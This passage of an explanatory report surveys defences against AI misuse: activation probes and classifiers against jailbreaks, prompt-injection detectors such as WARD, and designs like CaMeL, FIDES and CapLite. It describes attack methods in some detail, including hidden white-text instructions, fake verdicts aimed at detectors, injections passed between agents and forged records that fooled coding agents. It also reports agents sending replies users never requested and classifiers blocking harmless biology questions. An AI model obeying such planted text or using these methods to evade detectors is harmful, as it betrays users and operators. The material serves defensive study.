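- aₜ is the list of activations, the numbers that the model's layers produce when it processes token t. Anthropic's probe uses those from all layers.
- w is a list of learned weights, one for each activation, and w · aₜ is the sum of the activations after each has been multiplied by its weight.
- b is a learned constant.
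- σ is the logistic function, as in the training losses above, and pₜ is the estimated probability that the exchange is harmful.

A single odd token can produce a high score, so in training the researchers averaged the scores over a sliding window of M tokens:

z̄ₜ = (zₜ + zₜ₋₁ + … + zₜ₋ₘ₊₁) / M

The subscript m equals M, which they set at 16. Suppose one token scores 8 and the fifteen before it score −4 each. The unsmoothed probe would put the probability of harm above 99.9%, while the average score of −3.25 gives a probability of about 4%. If all sixteen tokens scored 3, the probability would be 95%. In live use, the system replaces the window with an exponential moving average, which mixes each new score into a running average and stores only one number.

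Training has a further difficulty. Each example has one label for the whole exchange, but a harmful answer may begin with several harmless sentences. A probe trained equally on every token would learn to suspect the harmless opening as well. The researchers therefore weighted the loss at each position by

vₜ = exp(z̄ₜ / τ) / Σₛ exp(z̄ₛ / τ)

where the sum runs over all positions s and the constant τ, which they set at 1, controls how unequal the weights are. Positions with high scores dominate the loss. The probe can then give the opening a low score at little cost, while a confident alarm anywhere in a harmless exchange is expensive. This fits the way the system works, because one alarm is enough to cut off an answer.

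The researchers estimate that a probe of this kind needs roughly 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters would need about 8 billion. On about 7,000 exchanges from earlier attacks, the probe did almost as well as a classifier based on Claude Haiku 4.5, although it flagged more harmless scientific questions. Averaging the two scores worked much better than using either alone, because the probe and the classifier tended to make different mistakes.

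Anthropic also says that a model's internal activity is much harder for an attacker to manipulate than its final output. The difference in mistakes gives this claim some support but does not prove it. An operator can add a probe only if it can read the model's activations, which most operators that rent a model through an outside interface cannot do.

### The finished system

The final version uses the probe on every exchange and escalates about 5.5% of traffic to the Haiku-based classifier. The score that decides whether to refuse is 0.55 times the probe's score plus 0.45 times the classifier's. In December 2025, Anthropic ran the system as a shadow deployment on production traffic for Claude Sonnet 4.5, scoring exchanges without affecting the answers.

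| System | High-risk vulnerabilities found | Attack queries | Computing cost, first row = 100 | Refusals on production traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 100 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 150 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 5 | 569,000 | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier | 1 | 198,000 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

The final system used about one-fortieth as much compute as the exchange classifier. Attackers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on it and found no universal jailbreak. They found one high-risk vulnerability in 198,000 queries, which is too few to show that the probe improved security over the cascade. There is stronger evidence that reading both sides of the exchange improves security. The three systems that do so had eight vulnerabilities in 993,000 queries, a significantly lower rate than the older design's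 (p < 0.05). The comparison is imperfect because Anthropic changed the rewards and half of the target questions during testing.

Anthropic's announcement gives 0.05% as the refusal rate on harmless queries, an 87% drop from the original system. In the paper, 0.05% is the share of all queries that the system would refuse, including any that it should refuse, so the false positive rate is probably a little lower. The 87% drop is relative to the 0.38% in the 2025 paper, but the researchers' rebuilt version of the older design refused only 0.073%. Both intermediate systems also refused less than the final one.

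### What has happened since

The attack that Cunningham and colleagues expected appeared within months. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (May 2026) reports an attack that got 92–100% of its queries past the latest deployed classifier on three protected Claude models, including Sonnet 4.5, with less than 5% loss of capability. The test used only 25 harmful biology prompts, but it makes the earlier finding that a successful jailbreak leaves the attacker with a worse model much less reassuring.

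In June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 with much broader classifiers. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company deliberately sets its classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless, so that an attacker who gets slightly past the boundary reaches only harmless material. Anthropic made this safety margin wider for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. Blocked requests went to the weaker Opus 4.8.

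Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* quotes early Anthropic data showing no such switch in over 95% of sessions. The safeguards were much more disruptive in some fields. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that the model's score on GPQA Diamond fell from 93.18% to 55.56% when testers counted blocked questions as failures. Users also objected to a safeguard against work on developing frontier language models because they couldn't see it. Anthropic told Fortune (2026) that it had made "the wrong tradeoff", and made the safeguard visible.

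Three days after Fable 5's release, the US government put export controls on the model after learning that Amazon researchers had used it to find software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards. Anthropic suspended the model for everyone until 1 July. It reported that weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities and that the method had not got past the safety margin. It still trained a new classifier, which blocks the method in over 99% of cases but also flags harmless coding more often.

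People can disagree about whether a bypass counts as a jailbreak. When a hacker known as Pliny the Liberator claimed to have got sensitive information out of Fable 5, the company told SecurityWeek that the post did not demonstrate a jailbreak. It said a true jailbreak has to defeat the core safeguards and give meaningful help. Anthropic is drafting a severity scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It would score how much a jailbreak adds to existing tools, how many tasks it works for, how easily an attacker can use it and how easily others can find it. Until such a scale exists, a statement that nobody has found a universal jailbreak means little unless it defines the term.

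The biology classifier shows the advantage of starting from written rules. At launch, it blocked almost every biology question. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), the company rewrote the constitution to spell out harmless uses, made new training data from it and retrained the classifier. In the company's tests, biology questions then triggered about 85% fewer switches to a weaker model. Virology, toxicology and molecular design remained blocked. In September, Anthropic reported that Fable 5.1 had fewer false positives than Fable 5 had at launch, though its cybersecurity margin was still wide. The company also reported finding no evidence of a jailbreak of critical severity.

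A classifier protects only the traffic that passes through it. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, reported in August that the biology classifiers had been off for 11 months in contractors' exchanges with the models. Like the bug in the 2025 bounty, this was a failure in the system around the classifiers. An operator has to test the whole path from message to refusal for every way people can reach the model.

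Other developers have adopted probes too. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, 2026) describes one that Reflection AI built for its model Beam. The probe has a small memory that it updates at every token, so its score can depend on what came earlier. Its training data has a separate label for each request, action or explanation, instead of one for the whole conversation. The probe caught 93.1% of harmful passages in long agent sessions. At the same thresholds, it flagged 5.44% of harmless test sessions, many of which were deliberately difficult, and 0.56% of ordinary coding sessions.

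The researchers set these thresholds by session because one false alarm can interrupt hours of legitimate work. Three general-purpose language models used as classifiers flagged at most 0.09% of the coding sessions, although they read each session as a whole and would be much more expensive to run continuously. Running the probe on an additional processor reduced Beam's output by only 0.6%. The probe cut the attack success rate from 8.27% to 0.56% on recorded jailbreaks that had beaten Beam's other defences. These attacks had not been adapted to evade the probe, and at least one still succeeded for 16 of the 88 forbidden behaviours in the test.

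### Detectors for planted instructions

None of these classifiers would help much with the delivery notice in the email assistant's inbox, because forwarding a message is not forbidden content and the user has done nothing wrong. A prompt injection detector instead checks whether the material an agent is about to read contains instructions meant to hijack the agent.

*WARD* (Cao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes such a detector for agents that browse the web, a small separate model that runs alongside the agent. At each step, it receives the user's request, the page's code and a screenshot, and labels the page malicious or benign. It needs both the code and the screenshot because white text on a white background appears only in the code, while an instruction inside a picture may appear only in the screenshot. The detector finishes before the agent chooses its next action, so it adds no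 delay.

The main training set has 177,585 examples from 709 web addresses and ten imitation platforms, including email and messaging services. Slightly over half are benign. Many of the benign examples also contain inserted text, in the same kinds of pop-ups, comments and emails that carry the attacks, so the detector cannot succeed by treating every insertion as hostile.

WARD caught 99.6% of injections on pages from sites absent from its training, while Meta's much smaller Prompt Guard 2 caught 9.4%. *Where Agent Defenses Fail* (2026) found a similar weakness in Prompt Guard 2 and a detector from Protect AI. Both flagged all three explicit jailbreak phrases but none of 19 bundles of test material. A detector that recognises the wording of well-known attacks may miss an instruction written in ordinary business language.

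WARD's false positive rate was about 0.25% over 7,605 steps of harmless web tasks, compared with 13.12% for one competing detector. WARD lowered the agent's task completion rate by less than half a percentage point.

### When the detector becomes the target

A detector built on a language model has the same weakness as the agent it protects, because it also reads the hostile text and an attacker can address part of that text to it. Cao and colleagues tested this by adding fake verdicts, written in the format that detectors use for their answers, to malicious pages. When the fake verdict was in the page's code, the detector WebAgentGuard-8b caught 22.9% of attacks, down from 85.2%. Fake verdicts also reduced detection by an early version of WARD, and the larger of its two models caught as few as 17% of attacks on one test set.

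The researchers then trained WARD on 10,500 malicious pages with text aimed at the detector and the same number of benign ones. After this training, it caught 100% of the attacks in every test with such text. It did slightly worse on pages without fake verdicts, probably because a message to the detector is strong evidence of an attack. A careful attacker would leave out the message and write a less conspicuous injection.

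In the last stage of WARD's training, an attacker model searches for injections that succeed, as in the SecPO pipeline. A second model checks that each one is realistic and malicious. The attacker keeps a record of what worked and what failed, both for the current page and for the whole platform. Successful attacks become new training examples. On these, WARD receives full reward for the correct label and location, and half for the label alone.

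The attacker, given ten attempts per page, twice as many as in training, got past WARD's two models on 3.12% and 5.62% of pages. In a separate test on text tasks such as summarising and answering questions, adaptive attacks succeeded about 3% of the time against WARD and 92% against Prompt Guard. WARD did much better than its competitors, but ten attempts is far fewer than the 800 that SecPO faced. Adaptive attacks have also beaten four other commercial and open detectors. Detection is close to chance when a message falsely claims that somebody authorised the action.

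### How many alarms are real

The share of alarms that are genuine depends on both the classifier and how rare attacks are. Suppose a service handles 10 million exchanges a day, of which one in 10,000 is hostile. Its classifier catches 90% of the hostile exchanges and wrongly flags 0.05% of the harmless ones.

- Of the 1,000 hostile exchanges, the classifier catches 900 and misses 100.
- Of the 9,999,000 harmless exchanges, it flags about 5,000.
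- Of about 5,900 alarms, 900 are real, or roughly 15%.

In general, if h is the hostile share of traffic, d the share of attacks caught and f the false positive rate, the real share of alarms is

dh / (dh + f(1 − h))

When attacks are rare, the share of alarms that are real depends mostly on how often the classifier flags harmless traffic. If only one exchange in 100,000 were hostile, fewer than 2% of alarms would be real, even though the classifier would be just as accurate. In the original example, catching every attack would raise the share only from 15% to 17%, while halving the false positive rate would raise it to 26%.

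The problem is worse for a detector that checks web pages. Khodayari and colleagues found known injections on roughly eight pages in a million. If WARD kept its 0.25% false positive rate on the open web, it would raise about 2,500 false alarms per million pages. Even if it caught every injection, over 99% of its alarms would be false. Attacks may make up a much larger share of a targeted user's inbox, but an operator seldom knows that share in advance.

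An alarm that is right 15% of the time can still be good enough for automatic blocking. The service in the example would wrongly refuse one harmless exchange in 2,000, which is reasonable if the 900 real attacks were attempts to get help with a weapon, but harder to justify if they were attempts to get rude jokes. The wrong refusals would also fall mostly on people whose work resembles misuse, such as biologists and security engineers, so the average understates the burden on them. Sending flagged requests to a weaker model instead of refusing them would make each mistake less harmful. If the operator suspended accounts after a single alarm, about 85% of the suspensions would be wrong.

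Human review is difficult at this scale. If each of the 5,900 alarms took five minutes to check, review would take about 490 hours a day, or more than 60 reviewers' full shifts. Reviewers would spend most of that time reading the private conversations of people who had done nothing wrong, and might well become careless. A further automatic check could help. If it kept 95% of the real alarms and dismissed 90% of the false ones, reviewers would receive 855 real alarms and about 500 false ones, but the system would miss 45 more attacks. A company whose email assistant handles 10,000 exchanges a day would have about six alarms to review at the original rates, which would take one person about half an hour.

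## Limiting what a deceived system can do

Training and classifiers both make a planted instruction less likely to work, but neither rules it out. An operator can therefore assume that an attacker will sometimes fool the model, and use ordinary code to limit what the model can do next. If the code blocks mail to unknown addresses, the model can't send mail to one, however persuasive the delivery notice was. *Applying Security Engineering to Prompt Injection Security* (Schneier, 2025) describes the aim as boundaries that still work after an attacker has compromised an AI component.

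Governments now give similar advice. On 1 May 2026, the US cybersecurity agency CISA, the US National Security Agency and agencies from Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom released *Careful Adoption of Agentic AI Services* (CISA, 2026). Mayer Brown's *Multi Agency Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Systems* (2026) calls it the first cybersecurity guidance on agents from these five countries, known as the Five Eyes. The 30-page document recommends over 100 practices.

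The Five Eyes agencies tell organisations to assume that agents may behave unexpectedly and to prioritise "resilience, reversibility and risk containment" over efficiency (quoted in *Five Eyes Guts Agentic Rollouts, Bleeds the Productivity Pitch*). They also advise organisations never to give agents broad access to sensitive data and to use them only for low-risk tasks, according to *Five Eyes Agencies Issue Joint Guidance on Careful Adoption of Agentic AI* (2026). An email assistant that can read a whole mailbox already has broader access than this advice allows.

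### Giving the agent less to misuse

Under least privilege, an assistant that only summarises mail gets permission to read messages but not to send or delete them. The permission should also expire, because a credential that stops working after an hour is much less useful to a thief than a permanent one.

Real agents often start with far more access than they need. *Caging the Agents* (Maiti, 2026) describes nine agents at a healthcare technology company where Maiti is an executive. One agent's settings file contained 12 API keys, the passwords that software uses to access other services. Another stored all its credentials in a file that every program on the machine could read.

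Maiti's design puts several barriers around each agent:

- A sandbox, which is a closed-off environment, intercepts the agent's requests to the operating system. A harmful command can damage only what is inside.
- A separate program, the credential proxy, holds the keys. The agent sends its request to the proxy, which adds the key and forwards the request, so the agent has no key to leak.
- An allow-list names the only outside addresses the agent can connect to. The software development agents can reach their model provider, the code host GitHub and a project tracker.

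The sandbox adds 2 to 5 milliseconds to each new connection, while the model takes 500 to 3,000 milliseconds to respond.

These barriers do not prevent misuse of the access that remains. An agent that is allowed to post to GitHub can post stolen text there, and a deceived agent can make any request the proxy allows. Allow-lists help even less with an email assistant that has to write to many different people.

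### The Binance theft

On 29 October 2026, thieves took $6.34 billion in cryptocurrency from the exchange Binance. According to Slashdot's *Binance Says Hackers Used Fake Job Interviews, AI Tool* (2026), the company traced the theft to months of infiltration through fake job interviews, a tampered developer tool and compromised internal AI tools. EconoTimes' *Binance Traces $6.34 Billion Theft to Months-Long Intrusion Campaign* (2026) reports that the AI tools helped the attackers reach the devices of engineers who worked on the company's wallets. Cabral's *Binance says fake job interviews and internal AI tool used* (2026) reports that Binance then rebuilt systems and withdrew credentials linked to the affected engineers.

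Press accounts of the Binance hack differ in how much they blame AI. The title of Landymore (2026), *It Turns Out Binance's $6 Billion Hack Happened Because Its Employees Were Vibe Coding*, attributes the hack to employees who let AI write their software. In The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*, a cybersecurity expert says the company's own AI tools became part of the hack, and also points to the risks from fake interviews and poor security around AI at work.

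From the reported sequence of events, the AI tools appear to have been one part of the attack. The attackers also deceived people and tampered with a download, so a safer AI tool might not have stopped them. But if an internal tool gave them a route to the wallet engineers' devices, tighter limits on what that tool could reach would have closed the route, whether the attackers had deceived the model or taken over an employee's account.

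### Asking the user first

An operator can make the agent ask for approval before a payment, a deletion or a message to a new address. This protects the user only if the user reads the request. Suppose the agent asks 20 times a day and one request in 2,000 is hostile. On average, the user would approve harmless requests for about 100 days before the first hostile one arrived.

In *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, Willison (2025) warns that people who are constantly asked for approval may start approving everything. Even careful people make mistakes, and Willison cites the security researcher Troy Hunt, who fell for a phishing message while jet-lagged. In *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025) add that an attacker can also try to manipulate the person whose approval is needed.

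Operators should have the system ask for approval only before actions that are rare or hard to undo. Code should copy the actual recipient and content from the tool call into the request, because a deceived model may describe a theft as a routine reply.

### Private data, untrusted text and a way out

To steal data through an agent, an attacker needs the agent to read untrusted content containing the attacker's instructions, have access to private data and be able to communicate externally. In June 2025, Willison named this combination the "lethal trifecta". The resulting rule is that no single agent should have all three.

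An operator can follow the rule by removing whichever capability the task needs least. An assistant that reads a user's whole mailbox can show summaries to that user without being able to send anything. A research agent can browse the open web if it has no access to company files. The operator has to account for every way data can leave the system, including web requests that carry data in the URL.

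The rule covers only data theft, so an agent with no private data can still delete files or buy the wrong product. The rule also doesn't work for the full email assistant, which has to read strangers' messages, see private mail and send replies. For that assistant, the operator needs controls that track individual pieces of data.

### Planning before reading

In 2023, Willison proposed splitting an agent between two language models, one that can use tools and one that reads untrusted text. Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind developed the idea into CaMeL in 2025. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, describe how it works:

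1. A planner, which the designers call the privileged model, reads the user's request and writes a program in a restricted form of Python. It never sees the content of an email.
2. A reader, or quarantined model, has no tools. The program calls it to extract an address, write a summary or do some other job that requires reading untrusted text.
3. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and makes the tool calls. It tags each value with where it came from and who may read it. A value computed from others inherits their restrictions.
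4. Before each tool call, the interpreter runs a policy, a short function that checks the tool, its arguments and their tags, and allows or denies the call.

The planner must write the program before it receives any results, so it needs each tool's output format in advance.

### A morning's email under CaMeL

Suppose the user asks the assistant to go through the new email and answer anything urgent. The planner might write this simplified program:

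```
for email in get_unread_emails():
    urgent = ask_reader("Does this need a reply today?", email, yes_or_no)
    if urgent:
        reply = ask_reader("Write a short reply.", email, text)
        send_email(recipient=email.sender, body=reply)
```

The delivery notice reaches the reader with its white paragraph intact, and the paragraph may completely deceive the reader. But the reader has no tool for searching the mailbox, it receives only this email, and the program has no step that looks for passwords. At worst, the reader can mark the notice as urgent and write a strange reply. If the policy allows a message only when the recipient may read everything used to write it, the reply is sent, because it draws only on the stranger's own email. The stranger learns that the address is active but gets no private mail.

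A different request shows why the tags are necessary. The user asks the assistant to send a contract to the colleague who requested it that morning, so the reader has to find the colleague's address in the email. The white paragraph gives the stranger's address as the colleague's. The program is still correct, but the address is false, and Willison's original design would have sent the contract to the stranger.

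Under CaMeL, the address carries a tag showing it came from an email, and the contract's tag lists who may read it. Since the stranger is not on the list, the interpreter blocks the message or asks the user. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) formalizes a similar case, in which an address extracted from an untrusted email remains untrusted wherever the program uses it.

CaMeL cannot keep a deceived reader from writing a false summary. It also can't carry out a task whose steps appear only in an email, such as "do what my manager asks in the last message", because the planner would have to read the message first. Somebody also has to write the policies and keep them up to date. Willison notes that CaMeL's designers acknowledge this burden and say that prompt injection is not fully solved.

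CaMeL's policies are also limited because it checks them one call at a time, while the program is running. A long task may therefore fail at its last step, and a policy cannot require that something happen later. Nikolaou and colleagues built an extension that checks the whole program before it starts. With it, a security team could require, for example, that every incident ticket the agent opens is eventually closed. If a possible run of the program breaks the rule, the checker returns that run as a counterexample, and the planner tries to repair the program.

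### When agents call other agents

CaMeL was designed for a single agent, but companies increasingly have one agent delegate work to others. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) show that a system can be insecure even when each agent uses CaMeL. They set up a coordinating agent, a database agent and a messaging agent, and asked the system to send a summary of job applicants to a colleague on Slack. The database contained a planted instruction to email the data to an outside address.

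The first two agents handled the planted text as data. But the coordinating agent put the summary into its written request to the messaging agent, which treats such requests as instructions from its user. The messaging agent's planner read the planted instruction as part of the request and added the outside email to its program.

Peters-Gill and colleagues also prove that this weakness exists in any such hierarchy of two or more agents with an untrusted source, if the agents can pass on what they read. To fix it, they give each request a separate field for data, which the receiving planner cannot read, and have the interpreter reject any request that puts tool results in the instructions. In a test with five models, attacks succeeded in 12.9% of trials without CaMeL, in 0.2% when each agent used CaMeL separately, and in none with the separate field.

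### Labels that follow the data

The planner in FIDES, which Costa and colleagues built at Microsoft, chooses one tool call at a time, as an ordinary agent does, so it doesn't need a complete program in advance. Labels on the data determine which calls the planner may still make.

Each piece of data has an integrity label, which is either trusted or untrusted, and a confidentiality label, which is the set of people who may read it. When the agent combines x and y, the result is trusted only if both were trusted, and

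readers(x and y) = readers(x) ∩ readers(y)

where ∩ keeps only the people who are in both sets. If Anna and Ben may read one email, and Ben and Carla may read another, then only Ben may read a summary of both.

Costa and colleagues give two basic rules:

- A tool call with consequences may go ahead only if the decision to make it, and everything in it, came from trusted data.
- The agent may send data to a group of recipients R only if R ⊆ readers(data), which means that everyone in R may read it.

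The confidentiality rule limits what a hijacked agent can leak, but it does not prevent the hijack. The integrity rule does, though it also blocks a lot of useful work. An operator can relax the integrity rule for particular arguments, for instance by requiring a trusted recipient while allowing the message text to come from a web search.

Under the integrity rule, an ordinary agent can no longer send anything after reading a single untrusted email, because its whole context window becomes untrusted. To avoid this, FIDES stores untrusted results in variables and shows the planner only the variables' names. The planner can pass a variable to a tool without seeing its contents, or have an isolated model answer a question about them.

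Suppose the user asks the system to create a calendar event if any of the last three emails contains a meeting request. The isolated model reads the emails and can answer only yes or no. If the answer is yes, the planner has the isolated model put the meeting details into another variable, which goes straight to the calendar. A stranger's email could produce a fake meeting, but a yes or no cannot carry an instruction to forward bank statements. Each answer's label records how much information the answer can hold, so a policy can accept a yes or no where it would reject free text.

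With GPT-4o on AgentDojo, 152 attacks succeeded against an ordinary agent, 21 against FIDES with its rules turned off, and none against FIDES with them on. No attacks succeeded against the ordinary agent either when it had to follow the rules, so the security comes from the rules. The variables help the agent complete more tasks while following the rules. Averaged over four simulated environments, the ordinary agent completed about 84% of tasks without the rules and 42% with them, while FIDES completed 50% with them. This 8-point lead grew to 16 points with OpenAI's o1, a model that reasons at length before it answers.

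The formal guarantee covers data that the agent passes on directly. Someone who can see which tools the agent calls, and in what order, may still infer a little about the private data that influenced those calls.

### Rules written by the agent's own model

CaMeL depends on a model that can write working programs, and several other defences have the agent's model write its own security rules. Xu, Liu and Nakayama (2026), in *CapLite*, tested whether smaller models can be trusted with these tasks. They ran four such defences on 15 open-weight models, 13 of them with 1.7 to 12 billion parameters, and compared them with their own design, CapLite. Each of the 13,935 attacked trials combined an AgentDojo task with a planted instruction.

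| Defence | What the agent's model writes | Models on which attacks succeeded | Successful attacks | Tasks completed without attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | 15 of 15 | 2,322 | 59.4% |
| Progent | A list of permissions | 14 of 15 | 676 | 43.8% |
| IPIGuard | A graph of planned tool calls | 13 of 15 | 435 | 40.1% |
| DRIFT | A planned sequence and constraints | 11 of 15 | 214 | 35.7% |
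| CaMeL | A program | 3 of 15 | 20 | 24.9% |
| CapLite | A plan, but no security rules | 0 of 15 | 0 | 28.1% |

A bad permission written by a model can let an attack through, but a bad program written for CaMeL usually just makes the task fail, because CaMeL's designers wrote the policies that the interpreter enforces. The CaMeL programs failed to run in more than 15% of trials on eight of the models, and in 68% on Granite-4.2-8B, which returned no code in those trials.

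Larger models did not write safer rules. Within the Qwen3 family, attack success against Progent rose from 3.0% for the smallest model to 14.2% for the largest. The larger models followed planted instructions more readily, and the permissions they wrote did not offset this.

CapLite takes the security decisions away from the model. Its code sorts tools by the verbs in their names and descriptions, so that "get" and "search" indicate a read, while "send" and "pay" indicate a write, an action that changes something. It blocks any tool it cannot classify. A task then runs as follows:

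1. The model sees only the user's request and the tool descriptions, and commits to a list of calls. It can leave blanks for values it has to look up, but no later step can add, remove or reorder the writes.
2. The model looks up information with read-only tools.
3. Code extracts possible values for the blanks, and the model chooses among them. The model also writes any free text, such as the body of an email.
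4. Before each write, code checks every argument that determines whom or what the write affects, such as a recipient, an amount or a file. Each must exactly match something the user wrote. A request that mentions $100 does not permit a payment of $1.

Xu and colleagues call the resulting guarantee write integrity. CapLite lists its writes before reading any tool result, then carries out only those writes, in order and without skipping any, though it may stop before the end of the list. The user has stated or confirmed every recipient, amount, object and destination in the writes it carries out. The guarantee holds regardless of the planted text, provided that the user, the tools and their descriptions are honest. It is therefore a stronger reason for confidence than the count of zero, which alone would not rule out a rare failure.

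Both parts of the design matter. On eight of the models, 53 of 7,432 attacks succeeded when the planner could add writes after reading the results. Without the final check, 106 succeeded.

The guarantee doesn't stop planted text from influencing which information the agent looks up, the date of a meeting, the body of a message or the final answer to the user. Xu and colleagues excluded 20 task pairs per model from their count because the attacker only wanted a certain sentence in the answer, which CapLite does not defend against. CapLite also doesn't track who may read what, so a message to a recipient the user named could still contain private information from another email.

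CapLite cannot repeat an action for every item it finds or choose between actions based on what it reads. If a recipient's address appears only in an email, it has to ask the user. The request to answer anything urgent runs into all these limits, because the user has not said how many replies to send or to whom. On Gemma-4-12B, which writes programs reliably, CaMeL completed 55.5% of tasks under attack and CapLite completed 42.0%. CapLite is better suited to small models and to requests that name everything important. It also uses fewer tokens, averaging 17,100 per task compared with CaMeL's 93,700.

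### False data instead of commands

An attacker can also plant a false fact instead of a command. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) studies text that imitates the records an agent relies on, such as the sender of a message or the result of an earlier tool call. A stranger's email might contain text formatted to look to the model like a second email from the user's manager. The agent still does what the user asked, but using forged information.

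Most of the defences described so far look for misplaced instructions, which forgeries don't contain. Choi and colleagues tested GPT-5.2 on AgentDojo with 935 ordinary injections and 108 forgeries. The ordinary injections succeeded 0.2% of the time and the forgeries 49.1%. The detector Prompt Guard 2 flagged none of the forgeries.

| Defence | Forgeries that succeeded | Tasks completed without attack |
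|---|---|---|
| None beyond the model's training | 49.1% | 86.5% |
| Random tags on field names | 28.7% | 83.3% |
| Progent | 22.2% | 81.4% |
| CaMeL, strict tracking | 0% | 36.5% |

Random tags work because an attacker can't predict the name of a genuine sender field. They do not help when the agent adds up a whole list, because it may count a forged entry with the others. Removing all punctuation that could imitate a record blocks most forgeries but also damages web addresses and file names that the agent needs.

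CaMeL can stop forgeries because its interpreter tracks where each piece of text came from, regardless of what the text looks like. A fake message from the manager inside the stranger's email still carries that email's tag. In its strict mode, CaMeL also tags values that depend on untrusted text only indirectly, for example because the program used that text to choose between two steps. Its normal mode let 23.1% of the forgeries through because a bug dropped the tags when the reader extracted a value. Choi and colleagues reported the bug to the designers.

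The forgeries also made human confirmation ineffective. The coding agents Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI asked users for approval before merging a harmful code change. But each agent had already accepted a forged record of a harmless change, so the reasoning it showed the user made the merge look safe. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have acknowledged the problems that Choi and colleagues reported. An independent check of the actual change would have exposed the forgery, but a user who has to do that gains little from an automated review.

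CapLite's exact matching, which accepts an identifier only if the user stated it, helps against one type of false data. Xu and colleagues planted records that matched the user's description of a file or event, so that the agent would act on the wrong one. The attack worked in 49 of 104 trials without a defence, in two with CaMeL and in none with CapLite.

### The cost in completed tasks

The table shows how many more tasks the same models completed without each defence when they were not under attack. AssetOpsBench is a set of multi-step professional tasks for groups of agents.

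| Defence | Models | Test | Loss in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| CaMeL, no policies | Fable 5 and GPT-5.5 | AssetOpsBench | 13.4 |
| CaMeL, no policies | Those two and three weaker models | AssetOpsBench | 21.6 |
| CapLite | 15 open-weight models | AgentDojo | 31.3 |
| FIDES | GPT-4o | AgentDojo | 34 |
| CaMeL | 15 open-weight models | AgentDojo | 34.5 |
| CaMeL, strict tracking | GPT-5.2 | AgentDojo | 50.0 |

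Better models appear to lose less, probably because they write better programs and recover from more errors. But the two lowest figures understate the loss an operator would see, because Peters-Gill and colleagues ran CaMeL without any policies. Those losses come only from planning before reading, and policies that control where data may go would block more tasks.

CaMeL's benefit is also harder to see with the best models, since GPT-5.5 resisted all 949 attacks in the multi-agent test without it. CaMeL may still be worth its drawbacks, because GPT-5.2 also resisted nearly every ordinary injection but accepted about half of the forged records.

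Wang and colleagues reached a similar conclusion when they tested eight defences on tasks that depend on what the agent reads. None was trustworthy, useful and fast at the same time. Some defences that control an agent's actions cost up to three times as much to run as an unprotected agent, and others refused so early that the agent was useless for complex work.

Some of the lost tasks are ones that an operator may not want an agent to do. Many of FIDES's failures in the banking environment came from requests to read a file and follow the instructions in it, which is how an injection works. An operator can avoid other losses by applying the strict rules only to actions that have consequences. Under the rules in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026), tool calls without consequences always go ahead, while a call that sends data out is allowed only if every recipient may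 read that data. The email assistant could then search and summarise freely, and would face the strict rules only when it tried to send or delete something. The user might still get a false summary.

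## How personal data leaks through a running system, and how to prevent it

Rules on tool calls mainly defend against attackers, but personal data can also leak without an attack, for example when a helpful assistant includes too much in a reply. Personal data can leave a running system by four routes, and each needs its own control.

| Route | What happens | In the email assistant | Main control |
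|---|---|---|---|
| Training text | The model repeats something it memorised | It prints the phone number of a person the user has never met | Differential privacy in training |
| Retrieved documents | The harness fetches a document that the person asking may not open | An employee's question brings up the salary list | An access check before retrieval |
| Memory | A note from one conversation turns up in another | A remark made in private appears in a group thread | A record of who may see each note |
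| Outgoing data | The agent puts data into a message or a web request | A reply to the manager mentions a medical appointment | Closed channels, and less data for each task |

### When a disclosure is wrong

Under contextual integrity, a theory the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum proposed in 2004, a flow of information is appropriate when it fits the norms of the setting the information comes from. *Loose Lips* (2026) gives the example of medical data, which a patient may properly share with a physician but would not expect a bank's loan officer to see. A tool that only looks for sensitive words cannot tell these two cases apart, because the data is the same in both.

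The theory describes an information flow by five parameters. Suppose the user's manager emails to ask whether the user can join a client call on Thursday at two, and the assistant drafts a reply. The mailbox also contains a clinic's confirmation of an appointment at that time.

| Parameter | Question | In this reply |
|---|---|---|
| Sender | Who passes the information on? | The user, through the assistant |
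| Receiver | Who gets it? | The manager |
| Subject | Whom is it about? | The user |
| Information type | What kind of information is it? | Availability on Thursday, or a medical appointment |
| Transmission principle | On what terms does it flow? | The manager asked in order to plan a call |

Telling a manager "I'm not free on Thursday afternoon" fits workplace norms, but "I have a clinic appointment at two" does not, even though it is true and answers the question. Changing one parameter can make it appropriate to share the appointment. The assistant may tell the clinic's receptionist (a different receiver), or the manager if the user has asked it to explain the absence (a different transmission principle).

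Agents often get the last parameter wrong. *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian, 2026) tested an email assistant on tasks in which the user asked only for a summary. Llama-3.3-70B still replied to 49.8% of ordinary emails, some of which said that an automatic reply would be fine. A version trained with SecAlign to resist planted instructions replied to 85.1%. When one message contained several requests, permission for one carried over to another in up to 65% of cases.

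Contextual integrity does not supply the norms, and people disagree about them. Researchers who test agents usually keep only the clear cases.

### Memorised training text

Training adjusts a model's weights to make the training text more probable, so the model may learn to reproduce some passages word for word. In a study published in 2021, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues generated a large amount of text with OpenAI's GPT-2, picked out 1,800 passages they suspected were memorised, and confirmed that 604 were copies of training data. Some contained names, phone numbers and email addresses. In 2023, a team that included Carlini extracted more than 10,000 memorised passages from ChatGPT with about $200 of queries.

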